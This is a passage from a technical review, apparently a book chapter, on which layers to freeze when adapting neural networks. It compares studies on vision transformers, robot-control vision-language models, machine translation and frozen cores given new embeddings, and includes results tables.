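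### The best layers to train depend on what changed

The rule suggests freezing the early layers and retraining the last few, as many engineers do. Lee and colleagues found cases in which the reverse works better. In experiments other than the damaged-network test, they took networks trained on ordinary datasets and trained a single block at a time on a small number of labelled images that differed from the old ones in some particular way.

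In one experiment, a classifier trained on clean photographs had to adapt to corrupted versions using 1,000 corrupted images. Training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost 3% on average. When the classes stayed the same but contained new subtypes (different vegetables under "vegetables", for example), training a middle block worked best. When the experimenters kept the images but reversed the labels, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on, training the last layer worked best.

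Their explanation is that each change affects one stage of the processing and leaves the rest usable. Pixel noise disrupts edge detection, but a cat still has the same parts. Reversed labels change only which answer belongs to which features. This fits the results of Yosinski and colleagues, who found that early layers were general across sets of classes, since their two halves of ImageNet contained the same sort of photographs and differed only in their classes. Nobody had tested whether early layers were also general across kinds of image damage, and they turn out to be the layers that most need to change when images are damaged.

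The same pattern appeared on two datasets with naturally occurring differences. Camelyon17 contains medical images from several hospitals, with differences in lighting, and FMoW contains satellite photographs of buildings and land from different regions and years. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

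| Part trained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Patch embedding | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Full training can in principle reach every network that partial training can, so results where partial training does better need careful interpretation. Freezing prevents overfitting to a small dataset here. On the corrupted photographs, the advantage of training only the first block shrank as the number of training images grew. The gaps on the medical and satellite images were smaller with a different optimiser.

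Another of their experiments shows the protective effect more directly. They adapted a network to corrupted ImageNet photographs one image at a time, without labels. Accuracy before adaptation was 46.5%. When the network kept its updates from image to image, training all layers lowered accuracy to 1.8%, while training only the first block raised it to 49.0%. When they restored the original weights after every image, training all layers did slightly better than training only the first block (47.8% against 46.7%). Freezing the other layers therefore helped mostly because it stopped damage from building up, not simply because the early layers were the right place for the change.

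### Where to start unfreezing a vision transformer

Lee and colleagues trained one block at a time, whereas Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, varied the depth at which training starts. They froze the blocks of a vision transformer before a chosen starting block and trained low-rank adapters in that block and all later ones. They tried nine starting blocks, from the first to the last. They tested six pretrained transformers on nine tasks, including finding objects, estimating distance and tracing edges, with five random seeds each. They also trained a small output layer in every run.

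Training only the last few blocks gave poor results. For DINOv3, a family of networks that learn from images without labels, the best block to start training from was about a quarter of the way up. For AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input, it was about a tenth of the way up. Training adapters in every block was often worse than leaving the first few unchanged, especially for DINOv3 and for MAE, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches. These results fit the old rule insofar as the earliest blocks were worth keeping for nine different tasks, but they conflict with the recipe of retraining only the top. Where the general layers end seems to depend on how the network was pretrained.

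Mohan and colleagues also tried to predict the best starting depth without any training. They showed each network striped patterns at 36 angles and measured, block by block, whether patterns with similar angles produced similar responses. The link between angle and response was strongest at or near the best starting depth in all six networks, and none of the nine candidate measures predicted that depth better. But in another of their experiments, MAE's score on this measure kept rising until the last block, which was a poor place to start.

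The experiment lacks some controls that would make its conclusion firmer. Starting earlier means training more adapters, and the experiment didn't keep the number of trainable parameters equal across depths. It also used the same learning rate for all depths. It combined scores from the nine tasks after rescaling each task so that the worst depth scored 0 and the best scored 1, which shows which depth is best but not by how much. Each run trained on only 983 images, so some of the advantage of freezing early blocks may again come from reduced overfitting, and it could shrink with a larger dataset.

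### When freezing part of an encoder is worse than freezing all of it

In one recent study, freezing more of a network did not make it steadily harder to adapt. Bae, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining*, trained a network to reconstruct what a mouse was watching from calcium imaging of its visual cortex, which makes neurons glow when they are active. They pretrained an encoder on types of neuron with regular activity, then fine-tuned the network on less regular types from other animals. The new neurons had no counterpart in the pretraining data, so their input embeddings started from random values.

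After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reconstructed film frames better than a network trained from scratch, with a similarity score of 0.593 against 0.528, where 1 is a perfect copy. Freezing only the early, middle or late layers of the encoder led to what the researchers call catastrophic failures. Freezing the entire encoder preserved the layout of the picture better but still lost fine detail. They conclude that pretrained knowledge is spread across the encoder and that its parts have to adapt together.

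The conclusion may be right, but the experiment supports it less than it appears to. With only the middle layers frozen, training could have left the early and late layers unchanged and matched the result of freezing everything. Every partly frozen run therefore had a better solution available, but training reached a different one. This suggests optimisation problems or overfitting, as in the same-task control of Yosinski and colleagues, although here the trainable layers started at their pretrained values. Input drift could also contribute, and none of these effects would show where the network stores the old knowledge.

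Bae and colleagues also found that the encoder's weights changed by only 0.18% during ordinary fine-tuning, while the biases of the output layer grew more than twelvefold. They take this as a sign that the encoder was already nearly right. But Zhang and colleagues found, by reverting layers, that how far a layer's weights move is a weak guide to the layer's importance, and the freezing runs suggest that the encoder's small change mattered. The evidence from those runs is only example images without scores, so it is best treated as a reason to repeat the experiment.

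### Vision and language modules in robot-control models

In larger systems, an experimenter can freeze whole modules with known functions. A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, to a language model that processes those vectors along with text. Some designs keep the language model frozen and train only an adapter that supplies its image input. Robotics researchers usually train the combined model further on recorded demonstrations, so that it produces movements from a camera image and an instruction. They have to work out which modules need no further training.

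In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted several vision-language models into robot controllers in the same simple way, adding less than 1% new parameters, and froze either the vision encoder or the word embeddings. In Calvin, a simulated tabletop, the score is the average number of tasks the robot completes in a sequence of five. In SimplerEnv, it is the success rate on four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

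| Model and benchmark | Nothing frozen | Vision encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B, Calvin | 3.856 | 2.855 | 3.849 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, Calvin | 4.057 | 2.823 | 3.874 |
| Paligemma-1, Calvin | 3.506 | 0.495 | 3.485 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B, SimplerEnv | 48.00 | 23.95 | 46.88 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B, SimplerEnv | 46.75 | 25.50 | 48.96 |
| Paligemma-1, SimplerEnv | 55.25 | 13.25 | 52.25 |

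The number of trainable parameters cannot explain the difference. With its vision encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion parameters to train, twice as many as the smaller model has in total, but it did much worse than the smaller model with nothing frozen. The larger model's word embeddings are nearly as large as its vision encoder, at about 0.5 against 0.7 billion parameters, so freezing them comes close to a matched control. The finding that freezing the embeddings did no harm is less informative about language. Robot instructions use a small vocabulary, and a row of the embedding table receives a gradient only when its token occurs, so most rows would probably have stayed the same without freezing.

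A vision encoder trained on enormous numbers of pictures may still need to change because it has seen few simulated scenes. The team tested this explanation with Qwen3VL-4B and real photographs of robots at work. In an extra training stage, the model learned to predict the robot's actions from these photographs, with the vision encoder either frozen or trainable. The team then trained the controller with the encoder frozen. On SimplerEnv, the controller succeeded in 27.6% of trials without the extra stage, 28.0% when the encoder was frozen during that stage, and 45.7% when it was trainable.

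The photographs were real, so adaptation to simulated graphics cannot explain the gain. The team infers that controlling a robot requires visual details that describing pictures does not. This is plausible, but the encoder may also have benefited just from seeing robot arms and tables. Training it on the same photographs with a different target, such as captions, would help distinguish these explanations. Controllers trained from scratch performed very poorly on both benchmarks, so the pretrained encoder did hold knowledge that the controller needed, even though it still had to change.

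Two months earlier, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nearly the opposite advice in *MAPS*. They used robot models with two vision encoders: DINOv2, which is good at shape and depth, and SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. They froze different combinations of these encoders and the language model's early and late layers. The table gives success rates, in percent, on tasks like those in training and on tasks with new objects, scenes or goals.

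| Part frozen | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, new | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 8.9 | 83.0 | 2.5 |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0 | 15.0 | 92.0 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 33.6 | 89.0 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 1.0 |
| All language layers | 0.0 | 1.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| Early language layers | 0.0 | 2.2 | 91.0 | 4.5 |

Freezing vision helped in the MAPS runs, on the same four SimplerEnv tasks where it had roughly halved the scores of the Qwen models. With vision frozen, the scores in the two studies are not far apart, at 20.0% in MAPS and 13% to 28% in the Qwen study. With nothing frozen, they are much further apart, at 13.5% in MAPS and 45% to 60% in the Qwen study. So the studies may differ less in how well frozen vision encoders work than in how well full fine-tuning works. The MAPS runs used a much smaller language model,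 and their full fine-tuning may have overfitted or needed other settings. Until someone runs both recipes on the same model, neither result supports a general claim that vision encoders must change or that they should stay fixed.

The sharpest disagreement within a single paper concerns the early language layers. Freezing them wiped out performance on SimplerEnv but improved it on LIBERO, another simulated household benchmark. Huang and colleagues attribute this to biases that suit one benchmark and not another, but they used a different robot model on each, so the models could be responsible instead. The LIBERO scores on new tasks are also too close to zero to rank the options with any confidence. The effects of freezing are again not additive. On SimplerEnv, freezing either vision encoder raised scores on familiar tasks by about 17 points, while freezing both raised them by 6.5.

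The paper also proposes a compromise between freezing and training, which pulls each layer back towards its pretrained values during training, most strongly in the first vision layers and not at all in the last language layers. On SimplerEnv this scored 30.0% on familiar tasks and 35.8% on new ones, about the same as freezing DINOv2. On LIBERO it scored 88.0% on familiar tasks and 4.75% on new ones, about the same as freezing the early language layers. Its advantage is that one setting worked on both benchmarks, whereas the freeze that did best on new LIBERO tasks reduced the SimplerEnv model's score to zero.

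## Freezing parts of translation models

Translation models suit freezing experiments because the encoder processes one language and the decoder produces another. An experimenter can replace one language, keep the other, and see which components have to change. In *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Zoph, Yuret and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent model on a large French–English corpus and then retrained it on a small Uzbek–English one. They made its components trainable one after another. With only the source embeddings trainable, the model reached 7.7 BLEU. Adding the encoder raised this to 11.8, the decoder to 14.2 and the attention to 15.0. Training the English input embeddings as well lowered the score to 14.7, and adding the output embeddings lowered it to 13.7. English was the target language in both corpora, and retraining its embeddings on the small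 one apparently made them worse.

The components became trainable in a fixed order, so the gain at each step does not measure one component's separate contribution. Making the decoder trainable added 2.4 points when the encoder was already trainable, but it might have added more or less if the encoder had been frozen. Later experimenters varied one component at a time.

### A new domain: patents

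Thompson and colleagues kept both languages the same and changed the subject matter. They trained models on film subtitles to translate German, Russian and Korean into English, adding news and parliamentary text for German and Russian. They then adapted each model to patent abstracts. They tried five learning rates for every combination of frozen and trainable components, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain their results.

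Freezing any single component lowered the German and Russian scores by at most 0.9 BLEU. In a few cases it raised them by up to 0.4, which the team treated as trivial. The Korean model's score fell by 3.8 BLEU when the decoder was frozen, 3.3 for the encoder, 1.7 for the source embeddings and 1.5 for the output layer, but only 0.2 for the target embeddings.

The Korean losses may reflect limited training as well as the distance between Korean and English. The Korean model was trained on 1.4 million sentence pairs, against 28 million for German and 51 million for Russian, and it scored only 2.7 BLEU on patents before adaptation. Full training added 24.2 points. A component frozen before adaptation held values that were of little use for patents, so the other components had to compensate for more.

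Training one component alone worked better than the team had expected. The encoder was the smallest of the five, with 3.7 million of the model's 56 million parameters, yet training it alone produced the 20.1-point gain in German mentioned earlier and came within 0.2 BLEU of full training in Russian. In German and Korean the decoder came next, then the source embeddings, the output layer and the target embeddings. This contradicts the assumption that a model must learn new source words in its source embeddings and new target words in its target embeddings. The vocabulary may partly explain the result, because the models split unfamiliar words into pieces taken from the old training text, so most patent terms consisted of tokens that already had embeddings.

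Thompson and colleagues also measured how much each component changed, using the root mean square of the changes in its parameters. To judge whether a change was large, they added random noise of the same size to that component of the original model and recorded how much worse the model translated. The table gives the German results.

| Component | Parameters (millions) | Movement when all train | Movement when it trains alone | BLEU lost to noise |
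|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source embeddings | 15.4 | 0.042 | 0.305 | 0.10 |
| Encoder | 3.7 | 0.052 | 0.286 | 0.78 |
| Decoder | 6.8 | 0.047 | 0.275 | 0.52 |
| Target embeddings | 15.1 | 0.036 | 0.294 | 0.02 |
| Output layer | 15.1 | 0.058 | 0.222 | 3.00 |

Each German component moved about four to eight times as far when trained alone as when all five trained together, as one would expect if a single component has to make the changes that all five would otherwise share. But distance is a poor measure of gain. The Korean target embeddings, trained alone, moved further than any other component in any language and gained the least.

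The noise lowered BLEU by at most 5.5 points in any language, while full training raised it by between 11 and 24. The team concluded that the original model was already close to a good solution for patents. The result is suggestive, but gradient descent chooses parameter changes that affect the output, and most random changes to millions of parameters affect it very little. The team also had to measure the effect of noise on the old kind of text, because the Korean model's patent score was too low to be informative. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much the real changes, which were the same size but not random, altered the model.

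They warned against interpreting changes in any one component without considering the components around it, because the encoder and the source embeddings each seemed to compensate when the other was frozen.

### A new language: from Czech to Estonian

Kocmi and Bojar (2019), in *Efficiently Reusing Old Models Across Languages via Transfer Learning*, changed the language instead. They took two transformers that other researchers had built for a translation competition, one for Czech to English and one for English to Czech. Using 800,000 sentence pairs, they retrained the first to translate Estonian into English and the second English into Estonian.

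*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* reports exact scores from this design. The table gives BLEU after freezing one component and after training one component.

| Component | Frozen, into Estonian | Frozen, out of Estonian | Trained alone, into Estonian | Trained alone, out of Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 19.79 | 22.89 | Diverged | Diverged |
| Encoder | 19.65 | 20.61 | Diverged | 13.21 |
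| Decoder | 18.76 | 23.95 | 7.87 | 5.76 |
| Attention | 19.73 | 23.00 | 6.19 | 10.69 |

With everything trainable, the models scored 20.07 into Estonian and 23.35 out of it. With everything frozen, they scored 1.99 and 1.39.

Freezing the component that handled the new language, Estonian, reduced the model's performance the most. That component was the decoder when the model translated into Estonian and the encoder when it translated out of Estonian.

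In both directions, the largest loss came from freezing the side of the model that handled Estonian. When Estonian was the target language, freezing the decoder lowered the score by 1.31 BLEU and freezing the encoder lowered it by 0.42. That result alone would have been weak evidence. The difference is less than a point, and freezing the decoder might always do more damage, whatever the languages, because it sits next to the output. But that explanation doesn't fit the other direction, where freezing the decoder raised the score by 0.60 and freezing the encoder lowered it by 2.74. Both experiments used the same architecture, languages and Estonian data.

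The two starting models were trained separately, and BLEU scores for English and Estonian output are not on the same scale. The components also overlapped, because freezing the encoder or decoder froze some of the attention matrices too. These limitations seem unlikely to reverse the order of the components.

The model could still learn Estonian to some degree with its Czech decoder frozen. It scored 18.76 BLEU, compared with about 16 for a model trained only on the English–Estonian data. Decoder weights trained to produce Czech could evidently help produce Estonian once the encoder and the embeddings, which also serve as the output layer, had changed.

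Training one component alone was much less effective than it had been for patents, and the best run reached little more than half of the full score. This fits the idea that a new language requires changes in more parts of the model than a new subject does, though the models and training settings also differed. The runs that diverged are poor evidence that training a component alone cannot work, because Kocmi and Bojar reused the starting model's training settings, including its learning rate.

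In one version of the experiment, Kocmi and Bojar kept the Czech–English vocabulary, which splits an Estonian word into 2.3 tokens on average. In the other, they built a vocabulary for Estonian, which averages 1.1 tokens per word. They kept the old embeddings for tokens found in both vocabularies and gave every other Estonian token the embedding of an arbitrarily chosen Czech token.

Freezing the embeddings had little effect on the score with the old vocabulary but lowered it significantly with the new one. The frozen embeddings had the same size and position in the network in both cases, and only the match between their values and the tokens differed. Tokens kept their original vectors under the old vocabulary, but under the new one an Estonian stem, for example, could be given the vector of an unrelated Czech word ending.

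Distinct tokens still had distinct vectors, so missing information did not cause the damage. The rest of the network could in principle have learned what each vector now meant. In the model translating out of Estonian, retraining only the embeddings or only the encoder, with everything else frozen, restored the score to near the baseline. In the other direction, retraining only the embeddings was not enough, and even retraining only the decoder left a substantial loss. A poor initial assignment matters much less if the embeddings can train. Zoph and colleagues gave Uzbek words the vectors of random French words and found that a dictionary-based assignment sped up early training but led to a similar final result.

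*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* measures how well Czech–English models retained Czech while learning Gujarati. The model translating into English fell from above 20 BLEU on Czech to 15 by the end of training. For the model translating from English, performance on Czech collapsed almost at once. The book infers that forgetting mostly affects the decoder. But the English input didn't indicate which language to produce, and training always rewarded Gujarati, so the second model may have stopped producing Czech well before it lost the ability to do so.

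### Components frozen at random values

In the experiments described so far, the frozen parts had already been trained on something relevant. Bogoychev instead left the frozen parts at random values and trained the rest from scratch. The main model translated Turkish into English, was trained on a million sentence pairs, and used its embeddings as its output layer too. The table also includes two smaller versions of this model and a model that predicts English text. Lower scores are better for the text-prediction model.

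| Components trained | Translation, 213M parameters (BLEU) | Translation, 63M (BLEU) | Translation, 18M (BLEU) | English text, 38M (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.3 | 23.9 | 22.9 | 37.4 |
| All but embeddings | 22.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 118.4 |
| All but attention | 22.3 | 20.5 | 16.2 | 47.5 |
| All but feed-forward | 23.2 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 50.3 |
| Attention only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 209.3 |
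| Feed-forward only | 20.8 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 157.3 |
| Embeddings only | 4.4 | 3.9 | – | 131.7 |

In the largest model, training only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers achieved more than 85% of the fully trained model's score. Training only the embeddings was nearly useless. Bogoychev concluded that attention and feed-forward layers can largely substitute for each other in translation, and that embeddings are helpful but not essential.

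The conclusion depends on model size. Freezing attention lowered BLEU by 2.0 in the largest model, 3.4 in the middle one and 6.7 in the smallest. In the smallest model, neither attention nor the feed-forward layers worked well alone. The ranking of the two also changed when Bogoychev shrank one of them. With attention matrices much smaller than usual, freezing the feed-forward layers lowered BLEU by 3.0, compared with 1.3 for freezing attention. With the narrower feed-forward layers mentioned earlier, freezing attention lowered it by 3.1, compared with 0.2 for freezing the feed-forward layers. These experiments therefore partly measure each component's capacity, and not only what kind of work suits it.

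For the language model, the order was reversed. Freezing the embeddings tripled the perplexity, while freezing either the attention or the feed-forward layers raised it by about a third or less. Training only the embeddings also worked better than training only one of the other two components.

Bogoychev does not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that the source sentence leaves a translation model only a few sensible choices for the next word, while a language model has to spread probability over many. Spreading it well is easier if words with similar uses have similar output vectors, which random embeddings do not provide. The measures also differ. Perplexity gets worse whenever the model gives the correct word a low probability, while BLEU depends only on the words the model produces. Finding out how much of the reversal comes from the task would require scoring both tasks with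 the same measure.

Other experiments also suggest that random components can be useful. In *Echo State Neural Machine Translation*, Garg, Cao and Ge (2020) left all the encoder and decoder layers of a recurrent translation model at random values. Bogoychev reports that their English–French scores rose from 4 to 39 BLEU as they made more of the components trainable.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) split the attention mechanism into finer parts, using small language models built like Llama. Attention uses query and key matrices to compute how much each position takes from every other position, and a value matrix to compute what it takes. With the query and key matrices frozen at random values, the model's log perplexity on educational web text was 3.16, compared with 3.05 for the full model. It still looked up items in a list of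 pairs with 97% accuracy.

The model still learned attention patterns indirectly, so this result does not show that learned patterns are unnecessary. The random query and key matrices act on vectors from the layers below, and training those layers changes which positions attend to which. When Dong and colleagues fixed the pattern itself, making it independent of the text, log-perplexity rose to 4.08 and accuracy on the lookup task fell to 11%.

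Their results also limit the claim that attention and feed-forward layers are interchangeable. In a test of memorising random pairs of numbers, the full model reached 100% accuracy, the model with random query and key matrices reached 69%, and the model with random feed-forward layers reached 19%. Freezing the feed-forward layers also halved the number of trainable parameters, but this does not explain the whole difference, because that model stored only 1.13 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.25 for the model with random queries and keys.

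### What pretrained values add

Freezing a pretrained component tests whether the rest of the network can learn the new task using what that component learned before. Freezing a randomly initialized component tests whether the rest can learn the task when that component has learned nothing. An experimenter has to compare the two results in the same network to find out whether the earlier learning was useful.

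None of the three main studies made this comparison. Thompson and colleagues, like Kocmi and Bojar, froze parts of pretrained networks, while Bogoychev froze random parts of networks that were otherwise trained from scratch. The studies' losses cannot simply be subtracted from one another, since the tasks and models differ. Bogoychev's trainable parts could also adapt to the random component from the first training step, whereas Kocmi and Bojar's already depended on the frozen component's previous function. This may be why freezing random embeddings lowered Bogoychev's score by only 1.7 BLEU, while freezing embeddings with arbitrary assignments seriously damaged the Estonian models.

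Spare capacity makes both kinds of experiment less informative about where learning happens. If a large model can learn nearly all of a task in either its attention or its feed-forward layers, freezing either one will reduce performance only slightly, wherever the learning happens when both can train. Shrinking the network makes these reductions larger, but it may also change how learning is divided between the layers, so the results may be misleading about the larger network.

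How much of a model's capacity is spare also depends on how much it has to learn. The Korean patent models had the same architecture as the German ones, but freezing hurt their performance more. Current language models are thousands of times larger than any of these, so freezing part of one should usually cause only a small loss in performance. A large loss, or a pattern that reverses when the source and target languages are swapped, would be stronger evidence about what the frozen part holds.

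### Training only cross-attention

Cross-attention connects the decoder to the encoder, so training this small component might be enough to adapt a whole translation model. Bogoychev's earlier experiments hinted at this. In runs with trainable embeddings and random feed-forward layers, training only the cross-attention gave 18.1 BLEU, while training only the self-attention, which has more parameters, gave 10.3.

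Gheini, Ren and May (2021), in *Cross-Attention is All You Need*, took a pretrained French–English model and replaced either the source or the target language. They gave the new language random embeddings, which they always trained. They compared freezing everything else with also training either the cross-attention or the whole body of the model (the encoder, decoder and cross-attention). In a further run, they trained the cross-attention from random values. The table gives BLEU scores.

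| Trained besides the new embeddings | Romanian–English | Japanese–English | German–English | Hausa–English | French–Spanish | French–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8 | 8.7 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Cross-attention | 30.9 | 9.8 | 35.0 | 8.4 | 26.5 | 19.6 |
| Cross-attention, random start | 27.9 | 8.4 | 33.3 | 7.0 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| Whole body | 31.0 | 11.8 | 36.2 | 8.8 | 27.3 | 21.4 |

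Training the cross-attention came within 0.1 to 2.0 BLEU of training the whole body, although it updated an average of only 17% of the parameters instead of 75%. The encoder and decoder therefore hold a lot of knowledge that is useful for several languages. Japanese, the exception, is also the source language least like French.

Training only new embeddings achieved most of what full training did for a new source language, but much less for a new target language, where also training the cross-attention added 4.9 BLEU for Spanish and 8.0 for German. Kocmi and Bojar had found the same asymmetry with Estonian. Gheini and colleagues explain it by saying that a new target language affects two of the three cross-attention matrices and a new source language only one. In a standard transformer the opposite is true, because the key and value matrices act on the encoder's output. A simpler explanation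 is that producing a new language requires some change inside the decoder, where only the cross-attention was trainable.

The random-start runs come close to the missing comparison between pretrained and random values, but the cross-attention was trained in both cases rather than frozen. Starting it from random values lowered BLEU by 1.4 to 3.0 points for the new source languages and by 0.5 to 0.8 for the new target languages. The French–English cross-attention had evidently learned something useful for other languages too, and more of it was useful when English remained the target.

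Freezing the body also changed what the new embeddings learned. For each German token in a German–French dictionary, the team found the French token with the most similar vector. This was a correct translation 55% of the time when only the cross-attention was trained with the embeddings, but 19.7% when the whole body was. A frozen encoder works well only with vectors like those it was trained on, so training pushed each German word towards its French equivalent. This pressure was weaker when the encoder could change. The partly frozen models also kept more of their original ability. After the whole model was trained on French–Spanish, restoring the English embeddings gave only 0.2 BLEU on French–English, down from 35.0. The model that trained only its cross-attention and embeddings did much better.

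In *Recipes for Adapting Pre-trained Monolingual and Multilingual Models to Machine Translation* (2020), Cooper Stickland, Li and Ghazvininejad started from mBART, a model pretrained to repair damaged text in 25 languages, without any translations. They froze most of the decoder and then made one of three equally large parts of it trainable: the cross-attention, the self-attention or the last three layers. For translation into English, training the cross-attention gave the best or joint best score on six of eight datasets. This fits mBART's pretraining, in which it had learned to process and produce all these languages but not to connect a sentence in one with a sentence in another.

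### Frozen encoders and decoders in later models

The same mBART experiments tested the Estonian result more broadly, and it held in only one direction. For translation into English, freezing the decoder worked better than freezing the encoder on seven of eight datasets, by as much as 2.2 BLEU for Nepali and Burmese. If the Estonian result also held for translation out of English, freezing the encoder would work better there. Cooper Stickland and colleagues see weak evidence that it does, but their scores show an advantage for only three of seven languages. Since mBART had already seen all these languages, its decoder may have had much less to learn than a decoder trained only on Czech.

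The effect of freezing a decoder depends on the form of the output as well as its language. Dhole (2025), in *A Multi-Encoder Frozen-Decoder Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, froze the decoder of a 511-million-parameter multilingual model. This raised the score for turning data into sentences from 29.8 to 32.0 BLEU. For turning requests into structured commands, which look nothing like ordinary text, it lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 66% to 52%. A 2-billion-parameter model with a frozen decoder reached 68% on the same task. Dhole takes this to mean that a larger frozen decoder makes up for the loss, but the larger model also had a larger trainable encoder and was not tested with a trainable decoder. Freezing also helped with transfer between languages. After training on English requests alone, accuracy at identifying the purpose of Spanish requests was 61%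 with the decoder frozen and 52% without.

A frozen decoder can also force a new encoder to be compatible with the rest of a system. Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2020), in *Training Multilingual Machine Translation by Alternately Freezing Language-Specific Encoders-Decoders*, gave each of four languages its own encoder and decoder. They then added Russian by training an encoder for it with the English decoder frozen. The new encoder also worked with the French and Spanish decoders, at about 18 BLEU, although it had never trained with them. The English decoder could not adapt to the Russian encoder, so the encoder had to produce the kind of vectors all the decoders used. The team expected that freezing modules in turn during the original training would make it easier to add languages. This freezing improved translation among the original four languages in all twelve directions, but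 made the Russian results slightly worse.

Engineers still freeze trained encoders to protect them. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, the decoder first received one vector per sentence and later one vector per token. The developers trained only the decoder during that change to keep the encoder's representations stable.

How well one half of a model can compensate for the other also depends on how the two are connected. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) froze each half of several speech recognisers while they learned new languages. Qwen3-ASR, whose decoder attends to the whole recording, had an error score of 18.2 with everything trainable, 19.6 with its decoder frozen and 21.0 with its encoder frozen. Parakeet, whose decoder receives the audio one short frame at a time, stayed at 53.5 with its encoder frozen, hardly better than before training.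 An encoder that had never been trained on the new languages was therefore enough for Qwen3-ASR's decoder but not for Parakeet's.

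## Training only a new input layer around a frozen network

When Gheini and colleagues gave a French–English translation model new Romanian embeddings and froze everything else, it translated Romanian almost as well as when the rest of the model was trained too. Other researchers have used this design as a test. They pretrain a network, freeze its core (all the layers between input and output), and train a new input layer on another language or even on images. If the network performs well, they usually conclude that the core holds something general.

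The inference has some force because an embedding table is such a limited component. It gives each token one vector, whatever the surrounding tokens are. For a sentence with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the network computes

output = core(e(t₁), e(t₂), …, e(tₙ)),

and training changes only the table e. The table can record that a word is a plural verb, but it can't find the verb's subject, because that depends on the other words. Only the core can combine them.

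Suppose the new language were English with every word replaced by an invented one. The ideal table would give each invented word the vector of the English word it stands for, so the input layer would only translate and the core would work exactly as before. But the network can also score well even if nothing the core learned is useful. If the task is to tell business news from political news, training can give each word a vector that already indicates the right topic, and the core only has to pass these vectors on.

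### An English core with a foreign vocabulary

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, used the design to question a common belief. Multilingual models can often perform a task in many languages after seeing examples of it only in English. Researchers attributed this to a shared vocabulary and to training on all the languages together. The new method used neither:

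1. Pretrain a transformer on English Wikipedia, mainly by having it predict hidden words.
2. Freeze its body and train new token embeddings from scratch on Wikipedia text in a second language, with the same objective.
3. Put the English embeddings back, freeze them, and train the body on a task with English examples.
4. Swap in the second language's embeddings and test the model on the task in that language.

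The model is never trained on translated sentences or on task examples in the second language, which makes step 4 a demanding test. The body learned the task only from English vectors, so words in the second language need vectors that it can process in the same way.

The table gives average scores on two tasks. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In XQuAD, it searches a paragraph for the answer to a question. Each row for the English core adds one change to the row above it.

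| Model | XNLI (accuracy) | XQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly on 15 languages, 200,000-token vocabulary | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| Trained jointly on English and one other language, separate vocabularies | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| English core, new token embeddings | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| … and new position embeddings | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| … and noise during task training | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| … and adapters inside the body | 69.5 | 66.8 |

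The bilingual model is the closest comparison because it has the same vocabulary size for each language. On XNLI, the English core came within 3.3 points of it with new token embeddings alone, and within 1.1 points with new position embeddings and noise as well. The gap was 5.9 points on XQuAD, which depends more on how the words of a long paragraph fit together. New position embeddings widened that gap, mostly because the Turkish and Hindi models failed almost completely. Only adapters, which change what the core computes, closed it.

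Artetxe and colleagues also tried aligning the word vectors of different languages first and then training an English model on top of them. This scored only 60.1 on XNLI and 39.5 on XQuAD, much worse than training the embeddings through the frozen core. They did not try a core with random weights, so the scores alone don't show how much the English pretraining contributed.

Another of their experiments shows that a loss after transfer can have causes other than differences between languages. They trained cores on ten other languages, gave them English embeddings, and tested whether the resulting models rated grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones. On subject-verb agreement, where guessing gives 50%, an ordinary English model scored 86.5% and the transferred models averaged 62.7%. The team concluded that grammar is harder to transfer than meaning. But a core trained on English scored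 only 58.2% when they gave it new English embeddings, lower than every other core except the German one. Putting back its original embeddings would have restored all the grammar it had learned. Foreign grammar can't explain that loss, so it must have come from the retraining or from the small amount of text, 3 million sentences in each phase.

The evidence that knowledge of meaning transfers is also limited. The transferred models did about as well as the English model at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, but the English model scored only 59.1% on this two-way choice.

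### Cores trained on music, code and random words

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, studied what a core has to learn before it can be useful for Spanish. They trained recurrent networks on different kinds of sequence, froze them, and trained only the word embeddings on Spanish. Each language had a separate vocabulary, so no core could benefit from words it had already seen. The table gives the perplexity on Spanish text, averaged over five runs. The last column shows how much each core closed the gap in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) between a core trained on random words drawn with Spanish frequencies (0%) and one trained on Spanish (100%).

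| What the core was trained on | Spanish perplexity | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 513.7 | −2% |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493.2 | 0% |
| Piano music | 256.2 | 29% |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 171.0 | 47% |
| Pairs of symbols without nesting | 170.3 | 47% |
| Java code | 139.1 | 56% |
| Turkish | 118.5 | 64% |
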